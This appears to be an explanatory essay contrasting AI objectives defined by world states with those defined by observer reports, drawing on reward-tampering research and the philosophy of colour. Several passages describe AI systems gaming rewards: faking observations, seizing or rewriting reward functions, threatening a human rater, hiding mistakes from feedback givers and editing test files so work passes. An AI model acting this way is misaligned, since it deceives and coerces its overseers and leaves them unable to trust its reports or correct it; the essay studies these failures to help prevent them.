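# Specifying AI objectives by observer reports or by world states

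## Background: aims about the world and aims about reports

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's objective is whatever its designers build or train it to bring about. This can be a state of the world, such as a clean floor or a working program, or a verdict about the world, such as a high customer rating or a pass from an automated test. The two usually go together, since customers tend to rate clean floors highly, and for many purposes nobody needs to distinguish them. The distinction matters when a system can obtain a favorable verdict without producing the result it is meant to confirm.

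*Environmental goals*, from Arbital's online collection of articles explaining mathematics and AI, gives the example of a designer who wants a system to put one apricot on a plate. The system gets video from a camera pointed at the room. A person watches the plate and presses a button whenever they see an apricot on it. Each press sends the system a reward, and the system learns to do whatever brings rewards. If the person presses the button whenever there is an apricot on the plate and at no other time, then learning to earn presses is the same as learning to supply apricots.

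Arbital lists four ways the system could get the reward without providing a real apricot. It might make cheap fake apricots that fool the watcher. It might gain control of the physical button. It might change how the button relates to the signal, so that, for example, a button at rest registers as a press. Or it might take over the channel that delivers the reward, after which the button no longer matters.

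The list leaves out the space between the watcher and the plate, where a system could place a photograph of an apricot. It also leaves out pressure on the watcher. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, imagine a household robot whose owner rewards it through a remote control that works only with the owner's fingerprint. The robot seizes the owner's vinyl records and threatens to break one each time the owner gives less than the maximum reward. The button is secure, the signal is encrypted and the owner sees everything clearly, but the reward no longer depends on how well the robot does the housework.

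### Agents, observations and rewards

The button is a device from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The learner is the agent and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation (a camera image, for instance) and a number, the reward. A reward function is the rule or program that turns observations into that number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy, over many rounds, so that it earns more reward. In symbols, training searches for the policy π that maximises

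$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_{t}\right]$$

where r_t is the reward at step t, the expectation averages over the ways events might go under the policy, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the loop with a thermostat. The target is 70°F, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random. Over many episodes it learns a sensible rule, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F.

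Lambert's thermostat takes the temperature of the room as its input, but a real thermostat takes a thermometer reading, and the thermometer may be faulty or too close to a lamp. This is called partial observability, which means that the agent's evidence about the state of the world may be incomplete or wrong. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the observation as o = O(w, ε), where w is the state of the world and ε is random noise. The agent receives only o. One observation can also fit many states. A robot in a maze may have a sharp picture of a door and still be unable to tell which door it is.

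Standard treatments exempt the reward from this difficulty. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, places the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task facing the agent and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a reasonable way to pose a problem and suits a simulated board game well enough, but it poorly describes a button in a room. *REALab* (2020), which presents a framework for studying how agents tamper with feedback, states the underlying assumption that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward. The assumption fails once the agent and the feedback mechanism are in the same causally connected world. Even the score of a board game has to exist in some sensor or set of transistors, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out, and an agent with enough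 access to that hardware could change the score there.

### The chain from plate to button

Four links connect the apricot to the reward. The first is the world state, which is how things are, whether or not anyone observes or reports them. The second is the medium, which is everything that carries information from the thing observed to the observer, such as light, cameras, logs and summaries. The third is the observer, which turns this evidence into a verdict and may be a human rater, an automated grader or a reward function. The fourth is the report, which is the observer's output, such as a button press, a rating or a score.

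Everitt and Hutter draw almost the same chain for a human who rewards an agent by remote control, running from the state to what the human observes, then to the human, and then to the reward signal. The designer intends the agent's actions to affect only the state, but in the diagram they can also affect every later link. Formal models of tampering start from diagrams of this kind. Everitt and Hutter also prove that if an agent's objective is the total of its reward signals, any history with the maximum reward at every step is optimal, whatever the agent did to get it.

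A designer can attach an objective at any link.

| Link | In the example | Objective attached here | What could satisfy it with no apricot on the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World state | The fruit on the plate | There is an apricot on the plate | Nothing |
| Medium | The light that reaches the watcher | The watcher's view shows an apricot on the plate | A wax apricot, or a photograph in front of the plate |
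| Observer | The watcher's judgement | The watcher judges that there is an apricot on the plate | Either of those, or a drug that leaves the watcher ready to believe it |
| Report | The press and the signal it sends | The system receives a press | Any of those, or a threat, or a robot's arm on the button |

The table runs from world-based objectives at the top, whose satisfaction depends on the world state whatever anyone reports, to report-based objectives at the bottom, whose satisfaction depends on the report. The objectives in the middle rows have the same weakness as report-based ones, since a plate without an apricot can satisfy them too. Aims that depend on how things strike an observer resemble what philosophers call secondary qualities, of which colour is the usual example.

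A button press is a physical event, as much a part of the world as an apricot. An objective is report-based when it concerns an event that the designer set up to convey information about something else. One can tell the two kinds of objective apart by changing the report while keeping what is on the plate the same. This changes how well the system has met a report-based objective, but not a world-based one.

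An agent with a world-based objective still needs to observe. Someone who wants an apricot on the plate has to look at the plate to know whether it is there. They use what they see as evidence, so they would object to a photograph that blocked their view of the plate. An agent that only wants to see what looks like an apricot on the plate would not have that reason to object.

An agent's past rewards may not show whether it should aim at a state of the world or at a report of that state. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* illustrates this with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and an agent receives that number through a camera. So far, every reward has matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera's view. To learn which of the two matters, the agent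 can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the lens. The reward then matches the number on the paper, and the agent starts maximising the number in the camera's view.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), the paper behind the example, analyses a formal, idealised agent and concludes that it can "never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward to indicate that something pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute this. The argument applies only to an agent that treats both hypotheses as plausible and runs the experiment when it has little to lose by doing so. Whether training with rewards produces such systems is a separate and largely empirical question.

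### Why designers use reports

Even when people want an objective about the world, designers train on reports, because a training program needs a number and can compute one only from the data it has. The state of an office is not in that data. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot whose task is a clean office and whose cameras show part of the office imperfectly. If the designer rewards the robot for seeing few messes, it can do very well by shutting its eyes. The paper notes that, in principle, some reward function defined over the agent's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but that function tends to involve such complicated long-term dependencies that nobody can use it.

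Practical limits on observation matter just as much when the observer is a person. The best available measure of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. That would take too long to do for every training example, so the designer instead uses whether the user seems happy when they see the office.

The world state can be inaccessible even inside a computer. Murphy describes work on agents that play the video game Minecraft and follow instructions in plain English, such as shearing a sheep for its wool. The researchers had no access to the game's underlying state. Even with access, they would have struggled to tell from a single state whether the agent had done as asked. They trained a second model to score how well the last few frames of video matched the instruction, and used its scores as the reward.

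Large language models learn from reports at two main points in their later training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, applies where a program can check the work, mainly in mathematics and code. This narrows the gap between the verdict and the facts, but the program is still an observer. The gap may be almost zero for an arithmetic problem with a known answer. It is larger for software that has to work in circumstances nobody has listed, because the tests cover only some of those circumstances and the reward depends on which ones they cover.

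Human raters are also subject to partial observability. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives small formal examples in which the person giving feedback sees only part of what happened. In one, the person's choices fit the true reward function and one that rewards hiding mistakes equally well, so a system trained on those choices may learn to hide mistakes. Everitt and Hutter cite a similar real case in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand where it looked to a non-expert as if it was holding the object.

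Still, people get a great deal of good work out of systems trained on reports. The essay *Reward button alignment* considers a more extreme case, an advanced system that cares only about its reward button being pressed. The essay argues that people could get useful work from this system until it can manipulate them into pressing the button or seize control in some other way.

### Greater ability and broken correlations

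If that point arrives, it will be because the system's abilities have grown. During training, providing real apricots may be the system's only effective way to earn button presses, in which case presses correlate with apricots. Arbital's objection to reward buttons is that this correlation depends on the system's limited options. A system with more ways to act may find easier ways to earn presses than providing apricots.

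A measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, a general pattern known as Goodhart's law. The amount of bleach a cleaner uses in an ordinary office may be a fair guide to how much cleaning gets done, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can earn the reward by pouring it down the drain.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this point precise. They call a proxy reward function unhackable if increasing expected proxy reward can never decrease expected true reward. They show that, over the set of all policies (including those that choose at random), this is possible only if one of the two reward functions is constant, meaning that it ranks every outcome the same. So for any useful proxy for a real goal, some change of policy raises expected proxy reward and lowers expected true reward. A system of limited ability chooses from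 a smaller range of policies, where the two may well rise together, and the theorem doesn't establish how soon a more able system would reach policies where they don't. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, expect interference with the reward process to become more common as agents improve.

The evidence from coding is more mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) compares AI models' scores on tests available to them during the work with their scores on held-out tests of the same software. Nearly all the models, weak and strong, come close to full marks on the available tests. Stronger models do better on the held-out tests, so the gap is smaller for them, though it never reaches zero. Strength is measured coarsely, by score on a general-knowledge exam called MMLU, but the result counts against any simple rule that more capable systems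 cheat more, because ability makes both the intended solution and the shortcut easier to find.

A system may not take the intended solution even when it can. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies training in which models can edit both their solution to a mathematical puzzle and the file that tests it. Some models that could solve the puzzles legitimately stopped doing so during training, because exploiting the test earned a high reward with less effort. A very small share of bad examples in an earlier stage of training was enough to cause this in models that otherwise resisted it.

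## Secondary qualities and the three ways to change how a thing looks

Whether the watcher presses the button depends on what is on the plate, on the light that reaches the watcher, and on the watcher. Many philosophers have held a similar view of colour, on which a thing is green if it would look a certain way to certain viewers in certain conditions. In arguing at length over this view, philosophers have worked out a careful account of the difference between changing a thing and changing how it looks. There is a similar difference between supplying an apricot and getting the watcher to press the button in some other way.

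### Locke's distinction

Discussions of secondary qualities usually start with a chapter of about ten pages in John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Wilson, in *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, calls it the most influential and most discussed treatment of the subject in the history of philosophy, but adds that philosophers have not generally accepted it or agreed on how to read it.

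Locke uses the word "quality" for an object's power to produce an idea in a mind. A snowball has the power to produce the ideas of white, cold and round. Its roundness is a primary quality, along with solidity, size, motion or rest, and number. A body keeps qualities of this sort through every change. However often someone divides a grain of wheat, each part still has some size and shape. Colours, sounds, tastes and smells are secondary qualities. They are powers to produce sensations in us, and a body has them because of the size, shape and motion of its tiny parts. Locke thinks the idea of roundness resembles something in the snowball, but nothing in it resembles the idea of white.

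Three of Locke's examples vary the object, the conditions and the perceiver in turn. Pounding an almond turns its clear white colour dirty and its sweet taste oily, although the pestle can only alter its texture. Porphyry, a red and white stone, loses its colours when something blocks the light and regains them when the light returns, though the stone itself has not changed. The same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other because the hands differ. Locke explains warmth and cold as an increase and a decrease in the motion of particles in the hand, so water can warm a hand whose particles move slowly while it cools one whose particles move fast. He says shape never varies like this, since nothing feels square to one hand and like a globe to the other.

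The porphyry example also shows why readers disagree about what Locke thinks colour is. He writes that the stone has no colour in the dark, but also that its particles are arranged, night and day, in a way that can make it look red. The stone is therefore red at midnight if red is a power, but never red if red is something like the sensation itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997), revised in 2024, notes that Locke seems to hold both that colours are powers and that physical things have no colours as people ordinarily understand them.

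### A definition with blanks

Modern philosophers have a tidier formulation. Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, put it as a definition with three blanks:

$$\text{green} = \text{the disposition to cause experiences of kind } K \text{ in perceivers of kind } P \text{ under conditions of kind } C$$

A disposition is what an object would do in certain circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. Likewise, a cucumber in a closed refrigerator is still disposed to look green. Philosophers have refined this idea to handle odd cases, such as an object that would change colour just before anyone looked at it.

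Dispositionalism is the view that colours are dispositions of this kind. In *Color*, the philosopher Jonathan Cohen (2020) describes it as perhaps the most widely held view of colour. Shapes, by contrast, can be defined without mentioning a perceiver. A square, for example, is a closed plane figure with four right angles and four equal sides.

### Making a white patch look green

Suppose somebody wants a white patch on a wall to look green to a particular viewer. They could paint it green, or leave the paint alone and shine a small green spotlight on it. Byrne and Hilbert use this example, with the patch set among other coloured patches in normal light so that nothing reveals the spotlight. The patch then looks green to someone with normal colour vision.

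The third way is to change the viewer. After someone stares at a strong red light, a white surface looks greenish for a few seconds, and a more drastic intervention might make the effect last. In *How To Speak of The Colors*, Johnston imagines a ray that makes a red ball look green by acting directly on the visual part of the brain.

| Change | What it alters | How the patch looks to this viewer | How it would look to an ordinary viewer in daylight | Its colour, on the ordinary view |
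|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green paint | The object | Green | Green | Green |
| A green spotlight | The conditions | Green | White | White |
| An effect on the viewer's vision | The perceiver | Green | White | White |

Only the paint makes the patch green. A thing can also be green without looking green. Byrne and Hilbert describe a green car that looks a peculiar grey under the lamps of an underground garage. A driver who knows that no car is that shade may work out that it is green, but it does not look green to them.

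Dispositionalists can accept all these verdicts. They hold that a thing is green if it would look green to perceivers of the right kind in the right conditions, not whenever it looks green to somebody. The spotlight doesn't change how the patch would look in daylight. So even if greenness consists in an effect on viewers, someone who has to make the patch green can't do it with a spotlight.

Defining "the right kind" of perceiver as whatever kind is usual at the time leaves a loophole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument of this sort from the philosopher Averill. If everyone's eyes changed so that some physically unchanged yellow things looked red, those things would have become red under this definition. Philosophers can close the loophole by tying the definition to perceivers as they actually are, which they call rigidifying it.

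Coloured glasses are harder to place. They alter the light before it reaches the eye, so they seem to belong with the spotlight, but a tinted lens implanted in the eye would seem to belong to the perceiver. Boghossian and Velleman (1989), in *Colour as a Secondary Quality*, regard the boundary as unimportant. Having a standard observer can count as one of the standard conditions, so they drop the separate blank for perceivers, which does no harm in a theory of colour.

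### Two ways to describe the experience

K is still undefined. A non-reductive dispositionalist defines it as the experience of something's looking green. A reductive dispositionalist has to describe that experience without using "green" or any related word.

The reductive version would be more informative, because it would explain colour in terms of something else, but it is hard to carry out. One candidate for K is a bare sensation, like a pain. Wittgenstein imagined plants with patches that hurt anyone who touched them, and suggested that people would then speak of pain-patches as they now speak of red patches. Stinging nettles are close to this, and Byrne and Hilbert accept that a leaf is painful if and only if it is disposed to hurt normal people who touch it. But they deny that colour works the same way. Someone who feels a sting in their pocket, and then finds only a harmless piece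 of fluff there, is not tempted to think that the fluff misleadingly felt painful. But if they look into the pocket and seem to see something red, when the only thing there is not red, they have misperceived that thing. This is because seeing red involves an object appearing a certain way, while feeling a sting need not.

Christopher Peacocke holds that a region of a person's visual field can have a property distinct from red, which he writes as red′ ("red prime"). On his account, a tomato is red if it is disposed to give the region where it appears the property red′. Byrne and Hilbert doubt that this property exists. When they attend to the region where a red poker chip appears, the only relevant quality they find is the colour red. Even a person who faces the noonday sun with closed eyes, one of Peacocke's examples, is aware of a colour, a yellowish red.

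### The circularity argument

The non-reductive version avoids this search, but the word "green" appears on both sides of the definition, so someone who did not know what green was could not learn it from the definition. Boghossian and Velleman see a more serious problem. They argue that if such a definition were correct, nobody could see what colour anything was.

Boghossian and Velleman accept that some circular definitions are harmless. Defining courage as a disposition to act courageously is uninformative but true. Describing Sam as the father of Sam's children won't help a stranger identify him, but Sam can fit that description. He cannot fit the description "the father of Sam's father". They think the definition of colour is impossible to satisfy in the same way, because it places the content of an experience inside itself. Their argument, with red as the example, runs as follows.

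1. Red is the disposition to look red under standard conditions, and this disposition is what things appear to have when they look red.
2. So a fire engine that looks red must look disposed to look red.
3. It must look disposed to look red and not, for instance, disposed to look blue. By step 1, this means that it must look disposed to look disposed to look red.
4. The same demand applies to the longer phrase, then to a longer one still, and so on without end.
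5. Until the series ends, nothing settles which colour the fire engine appears to have. The series never ends, so the fire engine doesn't appear to have any particular colour, which is absurd.

Byrne and Hilbert reply that the argument runs together a property and the ways of describing it. Write D(F) for the disposition to appear to have property F. Leaving out the standard conditions, step 1 gives

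$$\text{red} = D(\text{red}) = D(D(\text{red})) = \dots$$

If step 1 is true, all these expressions name one property. The claim that the fire engine appears to a man named Griffin to have D(D(red)) could be about which property it appears to him to have. On that reading, replacing one name for the property with another doesn't change whether the claim is true, just as someone who has seen Mark Twain has seen Samuel Clemens. Every line of the series then requires only that the fire engine look red to Griffin, which can happen in a single glance.

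The claim could instead be about how the property seems to Griffin, in which case the wording matters. Swapping one name for another is then invalid, since a person can think they are looking at Mark Twain without thinking they are looking at Samuel Clemens. So either the lengthening series requires nothing new of Griffin, or its later lines do not follow from the first.

This seems a good reply for a dispositionalist who claims only that redness and the disposition are the same property. It does not help one who also claims that colours look like dispositions, and Boghossian and Velleman have a better argument against that claim. When someone turns on the light in a dark room, the light seems to reveal the colours. If colours looked like dispositions, they would seem to come on, as a lamp does.

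Byrne and Hilbert don't endorse dispositionalism either. They think the non-reductive version is coherent but that nobody has given a good argument for it, and they describe its chief problem as "not falsity, but insipidity". Everybody already agrees that tomatoes are disposed to look red to certain people in certain conditions. Identifying redness with this disposition leaves open what else is true of redness, which might even be a physical property.

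### Who and what count as normal

The blanks for P and C are usually filled using the word "normal" or "standard". Byrne and Hilbert admit that this raises a serious problem, but they set it aside because they think dispositionalism has deeper ones. But the definition treats paint and spotlights differently only if daylight counts as normal and a green spotlight does not, and that choice needs a justification.

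People with normal colour vision differ in how many of each type of colour receptor they have and in how much yellow pigment they have in the lens and retina. These differences affect which wavelength a person sees as unique green, the green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish. Cohen reports that people with normal vision locate it at wavelengths ranging from 490 to 520 nanometres. A single person's experience varies too. A lump of coal can look grey beside something darker and black beside something lighter, and clothes may look different at home than they did in the shop.

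C. L. Hardin, a philosopher who drew heavily on vision science, argued that we have no principled way to choose among these perceivers and conditions. As Levine (1998) sets out the reasoning in *Physicalism and objective colour*, if a thing's colour depends on the observer and the conditions, and there is no principled way to choose them, then there is no single correct way to assign it a colour. Hardin concluded that there are colour experiences but no coloured objects.

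Cohen explains why the objection has force by comparing red with square. A square tile may not look square to someone who views it at an angle, but we can use geometry to determine whether it is square, and so which viewing positions let people judge its shape correctly. According to the objection, the only test for whether something is red is how it looks, so there is nothing to check the viewers against.

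Pettit (2003), in *Looks as Powers*, finds a standard in the way people learn to use colour words. They learn that looking is the way to find out whether something is red, and that it usually gives the right answer. They also learn that when two people disagree, or one person disagrees with their own earlier judgement, something must explain it. Over time they have agreed on many explanations, including strange lighting, coloured glasses and colour blindness, and they treat these as obstacles to seeing colour. A thing is red if and only if it is such as to look red when no such obstacle is present. "Normal" just means the absence of whatever people would accept as an explanation of such disagreements, so nobody has to define it in advance.

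This account deals well with the spotlight. The patch looks green at noon, when the lamp is on, and white an hour later, when it is off, and the lamp explains the difference. The lamp seems to count as the obstacle, rather than the daylight, because of the assumption that looking usually works. If daylight were an obstacle, most ordinary colour judgements would be wrong.

Pettit's account is less helpful on unique green. Suppose one person finds it at 495 nanometres and another at 515. Neither is colour-blind or wearing tinted glasses. The pigment in their eyes may explain the difference, but it gives no reason to say that either person's view is obstructed. Pettit makes an exception for vagueness, so he could say that "pure green" is vague within this range, which would be acceptable for sorting fruit. Hardin's objection shows that normality has no exact boundary, but many cases are still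 clearly normal or clearly abnormal.

Cohen and Johnston both respond by making colours relative. Johnston holds that a printed patch in a magazine may be both red for people at reading distance and a mixture of yellow and magenta for people who look very closely. Cohen describes a thing as red for a subject S in circumstances C, and says that ordinary speakers leave these details out because they assume eyes like their own and the conditions they usually meet. This removes the need to find a privileged viewer, but it also changes what counts as a mistake. The white patch really is green for this viewer under this spotlight, and the viewer is mistaken only if they infer that it is green for ordinary viewers in ordinary light. If a customer asked for a wall that was green for them, in whatever light they saw it, a lamp could satisfy the request.

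Even a normal viewer in normal light can see colours that an object does not have. Johnston discusses the Benham disc, a typical version of which is half black and half white. When it spins about seven times a second under a bright tungsten lamp, coloured bands appear on it, yet few people would say that the disc has changed colour. Hardin showed that a dispositionalist cannot solve this problem by excluding movement from the standard conditions, because the eye itself moves constantly, and if all movement between the eye and an object stops, the object's outline and colours soon disappear.

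Johnston's solution is to add that a thing has a colour only if it is disposed to produce the appearance in the way that colour appearances typically come about. The spinning disc fails this requirement because it sends the eye very different batches of light from the same place in quick succession, and the eye has to merge them. The ray that bypasses the eye fails it too. But what is typical can change. Colour printing relies on the eye to blend tiny dots of cyan, magenta, yellow and black, and Johnston thinks this process has arguably become standard because it is now so common. If so, a method that would once have produced only an illusion of red now makes things red.

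### Rival theories of colour

Physicalists take colours to be physical properties. For a surface, the property is usually reflectance, the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. Byrne and Hilbert have defended a view of this kind elsewhere. The view explains the patch simply, since paint changes the patch's reflectance and a spotlight does not. It also plausibly explains why things tend to look the same colour as the light changes.

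Surfaces with different reflectances can look exactly alike, so the physicalist has to decide which group of reflectances to identify with green. Boghossian and Velleman also object that people can tell just by looking that two things appear to be the same colour. If appearing green meant appearing to have a certain sort of reflectance, they argue, people would first have to investigate the physical causes of their experiences. Byrne and Hilbert's distinction between a property and its descriptions seems to help here too, since a person might see a reflectance without recognising it as one.

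Primitivists hold that colours are simple qualities of objects, much as they appear to be, and cannot be analysed in other terms. Their main difficulty is explaining how these qualities help cause colour experiences, when the microscopic structure of surfaces seems to cause those experiences on its own.

Cohen's own theory, functionalism, lies between dispositionalism and physicalism. He identifies green with the property that disposes things to look green, and he distinguishes this property from both the disposition itself and any particular physical structure. He compares it to a can-opener, which can be made of steel or gold as long as it opens cans. Similarly, a banana and a glass of beer can be the same yellow despite their quite different physical make-up. On this theory, things would keep their colours even if there were no perceivers, which is one reason Cohen classifies colours as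 primary qualities.

Eliminativists hold that nothing is coloured, or at least not in the way it appears. Galileo wrote that colours would no longer exist if there were no living creatures to perceive them. Boghossian and Velleman, also eliminativists, conclude that colour experience is widely and systematically mistaken. Some scientists agree, including the psychologist Palmer, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes as denying that objects or lights are coloured in anything like the way people experience them.

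Common sense may not settle the dispute. The encyclopedia describes experiments that tested whether people think of a thing's colour as involving a relation to perceivers or as belonging to the thing alone. Participants split about equally.

The rivals nevertheless agree that the white patch should be described as green once it is painted, but as white under the spotlight. The paint changes the patch's reflectance, its disposition to look green in daylight, and whatever property gives it that disposition, while the spotlight changes none of these. Even Boghossian and Velleman defend the convention of describing things by the colours they appear to have under standard conditions, which gives the same descriptions.

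### From colours to objectives

A report-based objective has the same parts as the definition of green. The thing observed corresponds to the coloured object, the medium to the conditions, the observer to the perceiver, and the report to the experience. Getting the watcher to press the button is then like making the patch look green to a particular viewer. A system can do it by changing what is on the plate, what lies between the plate and the watcher, or the watcher.

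Boghossian and Velleman could treat the perceiver and the viewing conditions as one factor, but a designer has reason to treat the observer and the medium separately, because preventing a system from tampering with a camera is a different task from preventing it from drugging or threatening a person.

The comparison fails in two ways. First, for a dispositionalist there can be no fake green, since anything that would look green to the right viewers in the right conditions is green, so green paint makes the patch green. But a wax apricot on the plate is not an apricot, however much it looks like one. Changes to the thing observed therefore include counterfeits, which produce the right report without the intended state. Second, an experience has to occur in a perceiver, whereas a report can occur without the observer's involvement, as when a robot's arm presses the button.

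Much of the philosophical debate makes no difference to a designer. The circularity argument doesn't apply to an objective about button presses, because a designer can describe a press without mentioning apricots. It also doesn't matter whether colours are dispositions, reflectances or nothing at all, because a designer can choose what an objective will be about, while philosophers want to know which property, if any, the word "green" already stands for.

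The problem of specifying normal perceivers and conditions also applies to objectives defined by reports, because the designer has to decide whose reports count and in what circumstances. For many objectives, this is easier than it is for colour. Whether an apricot is on a plate, like whether a tile is square, can be checked independently of how it looks to the watcher, so a designer can test watchers on plates whose contents are already known. There may be no such check on whether a joke is funny, which some philosophers also regard as a secondary quality. If there is none, the designer has to choose whose laughter counts, and Hardin's complaint about arbitrariness applies fully.

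## A causal model of the routes to a good report

An agent can get the button pressed by acting at several points between the plate and the button. Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to work out where it has something to gain. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for the quantity it tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value at the arrow's start when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

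A diagram shows only the structure of a problem. Calculating what the agent should do also requires the probability of each outcome, given the variables that point to it. The agent's policy chooses the decision at each square, using only the information supplied by the dotted arrows.

### The path rule

Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. Effects travel only in the direction of the arrows, so influencing a variable can be a means to reward only if the variable lies on a directed path (a series of arrows that all point the same way) from an action to a reward.

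*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this rule for a single decision and applies it to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, and those opinions affect what the user clicks on, so a path runs from the posts through the opinions to the clicks. The system might therefore gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably. The opinions the user held beforehand also affect clicks, and the system would benefit from controlling them, but it has no incentive to influence them because no arrow runs from the posts back to those earlier opinions.

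The rule can exclude an incentive but cannot establish one, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another, and in a particular case the dependence may be zero. Where a path exists, the theorem guarantees only that some set of probabilities would create an incentive. The rule also does not cover side effects. A robot might knock over a vase because it stands on every efficient route to the plate, even though breaking the vase does not increase the robot's reward.

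When every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. For example, a robot that wants an apricot on the plate, and looks at the plate only to decide what to do next, has reason to wipe its camera lens because a clearer image helps it decide.

Researchers have applied these diagrams and their successors to several other problems. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists political polarisation by recommendation systems, and deception and manipulation by AI systems, alongside reward tampering.

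### Object, medium and observer in symbols

Two equations are enough to describe the apricot watcher:

$$O = O(S;\Theta^{O}), \qquad R = R(O;\Theta^{R})$$

S is the state of the things that matter to the task, such as what is on the plate. O is the observation that reaches the observer, and R is the reward. Θ^O ("theta-O") covers whatever determines how the state produces the observation, including the lighting, the camera's position and anything stuck to its lens. Θ^R covers whatever determines how the observer turns the observation into a reward. Θ^O replaces the random noise in Murphy's formula for observation. Unlike that noise, Θ^O may be something an agent is able to change on purpose.

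These equations simplify the models in Everitt and colleagues' paper. In one of those models the reward can depend directly on the state, and in another it can depend on the whole history of observations and actions. The simpler form is enough for one verdict on one plate.

Everitt and colleagues do not discuss colour, but S, Θ^O and Θ^R correspond closely to the object, the conditions and the perceiver. With the white patch, paint changes S, a green spotlight changes Θ^O, and staring at a red light changes Θ^R. An agent whose action is A has a path to reward through each:

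$$A \rightarrow S \rightarrow O \rightarrow R$$

$$A \rightarrow \Theta^{O} \rightarrow O \rightarrow R$$

$$A \rightarrow \Theta^{R} \rightarrow R$$

An agent that puts an apricot on the plate uses the path through S. One that holds a photograph in front of the plate uses the path through Θ^O, and the plate's contents no longer affect what the watcher sees. An agent that drugs or threatens the watcher, or rewrites a scoring program, uses the path through Θ^R. Everitt and colleagues count interfering with a scoring program's output as the same kind of tampering as interfering with the program itself, so the robot's arm on the button also counts as using this path.

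Textbook reinforcement learning leaves out the path through Θ^R because it puts the source of reward beyond the agent's reach. The path is easiest to see when a system keeps learning after release, because it then acts in the same world as the computer that calculates its rewards. Even then, the agent can change only later versions of the reward function, since the version in force when it acts is already fixed.

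### Two worlds of rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the last two paths with gridworlds, which are simulated boards of squares. The agent moves one square at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its designers want diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. In the basic version, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in that area minus the number of rocks, and the agent cannot tamper.

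The first variant lets the agent change the reward function. The reward at step t becomes

$$R_t = \Theta^{R}_{\text{diamond},t}\times(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{R}_{\text{rock},t}\times(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each weight is either +1 or −1 and has its own square on the board. The agent flips a weight by stepping on its square. At the start the weights mistakenly reward rocks instead of diamonds. A user stands on another square, and when the agent visits that square, the user sets the weights to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The designers intend the agent to visit the user and then collect diamonds.

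A standard reward maximiser, which chooses actions to maximise the total reward it will actually receive, instead sets both weights to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. Each rock in the goal area then adds a point when it should subtract one. The agent still delivers diamonds, so a designer who checked only for diamonds would not notice the problem.

In the second variant, the reward function stays fixed, but its input covers only the four squares above and to the right of the agent. It gives reward for each diamond that appears in the visible part of the goal area. Stepping on one special square adds a fake diamond to the view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to small pictures taped to a camera lens, since they stay in view wherever the agent goes. Trying to add a fifth fake clears them all. The best policy for a standard reward maximiser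 is to collect four fake diamonds and walk to the goal area. Every visible square there then appears to hold a diamond, whether or not the agent has brought any.

These results describe the best possible policies in the two worlds. They do not show that a system in training would find them, although *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites evidence that leading AI systems can do weak forms of this in purpose-built test scenarios.

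Faking the view can also hinder the agent. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, an agent that covers the lens with fake diamonds may no longer see where it is going. With separate cameras, it can fake the reward function's view and still see clearly, which strengthens the incentive to do so.

### What counts as tampering

Some changes to Θ^O or Θ^R are welcome and don't count as tampering. For example, a robot changes Θ^O when it switches on a lamp so that the watcher can see the plate. In the first gridworld, the designers want the agent to visit the user, and the visit changes the reward function. The diagram has the same arrows for welcome changes and for tampering, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

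Everitt and colleagues therefore rely on the designer's intentions to define tampering. An agent tampers with the input to the reward function when it changes the relation between the observation and the relevant facts beyond its "intended range of variation". A robot that turns its head changes what it sees but stays within that range. An agent tampers with the reward function itself when it violates a condition the designer assumed, such as that the agent will not edit the program or avoid the user.

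Dispositionalists about colour need normal viewers and normal light for a similar reason. A designer is in a somewhat better position because they installed the camera for a purpose and can say what it was. Still, nobody can list every acceptable change in advance. In a record of the conversation, persuading a rater to correct a real mistake may look much like persuading a rater to ignore a mess.

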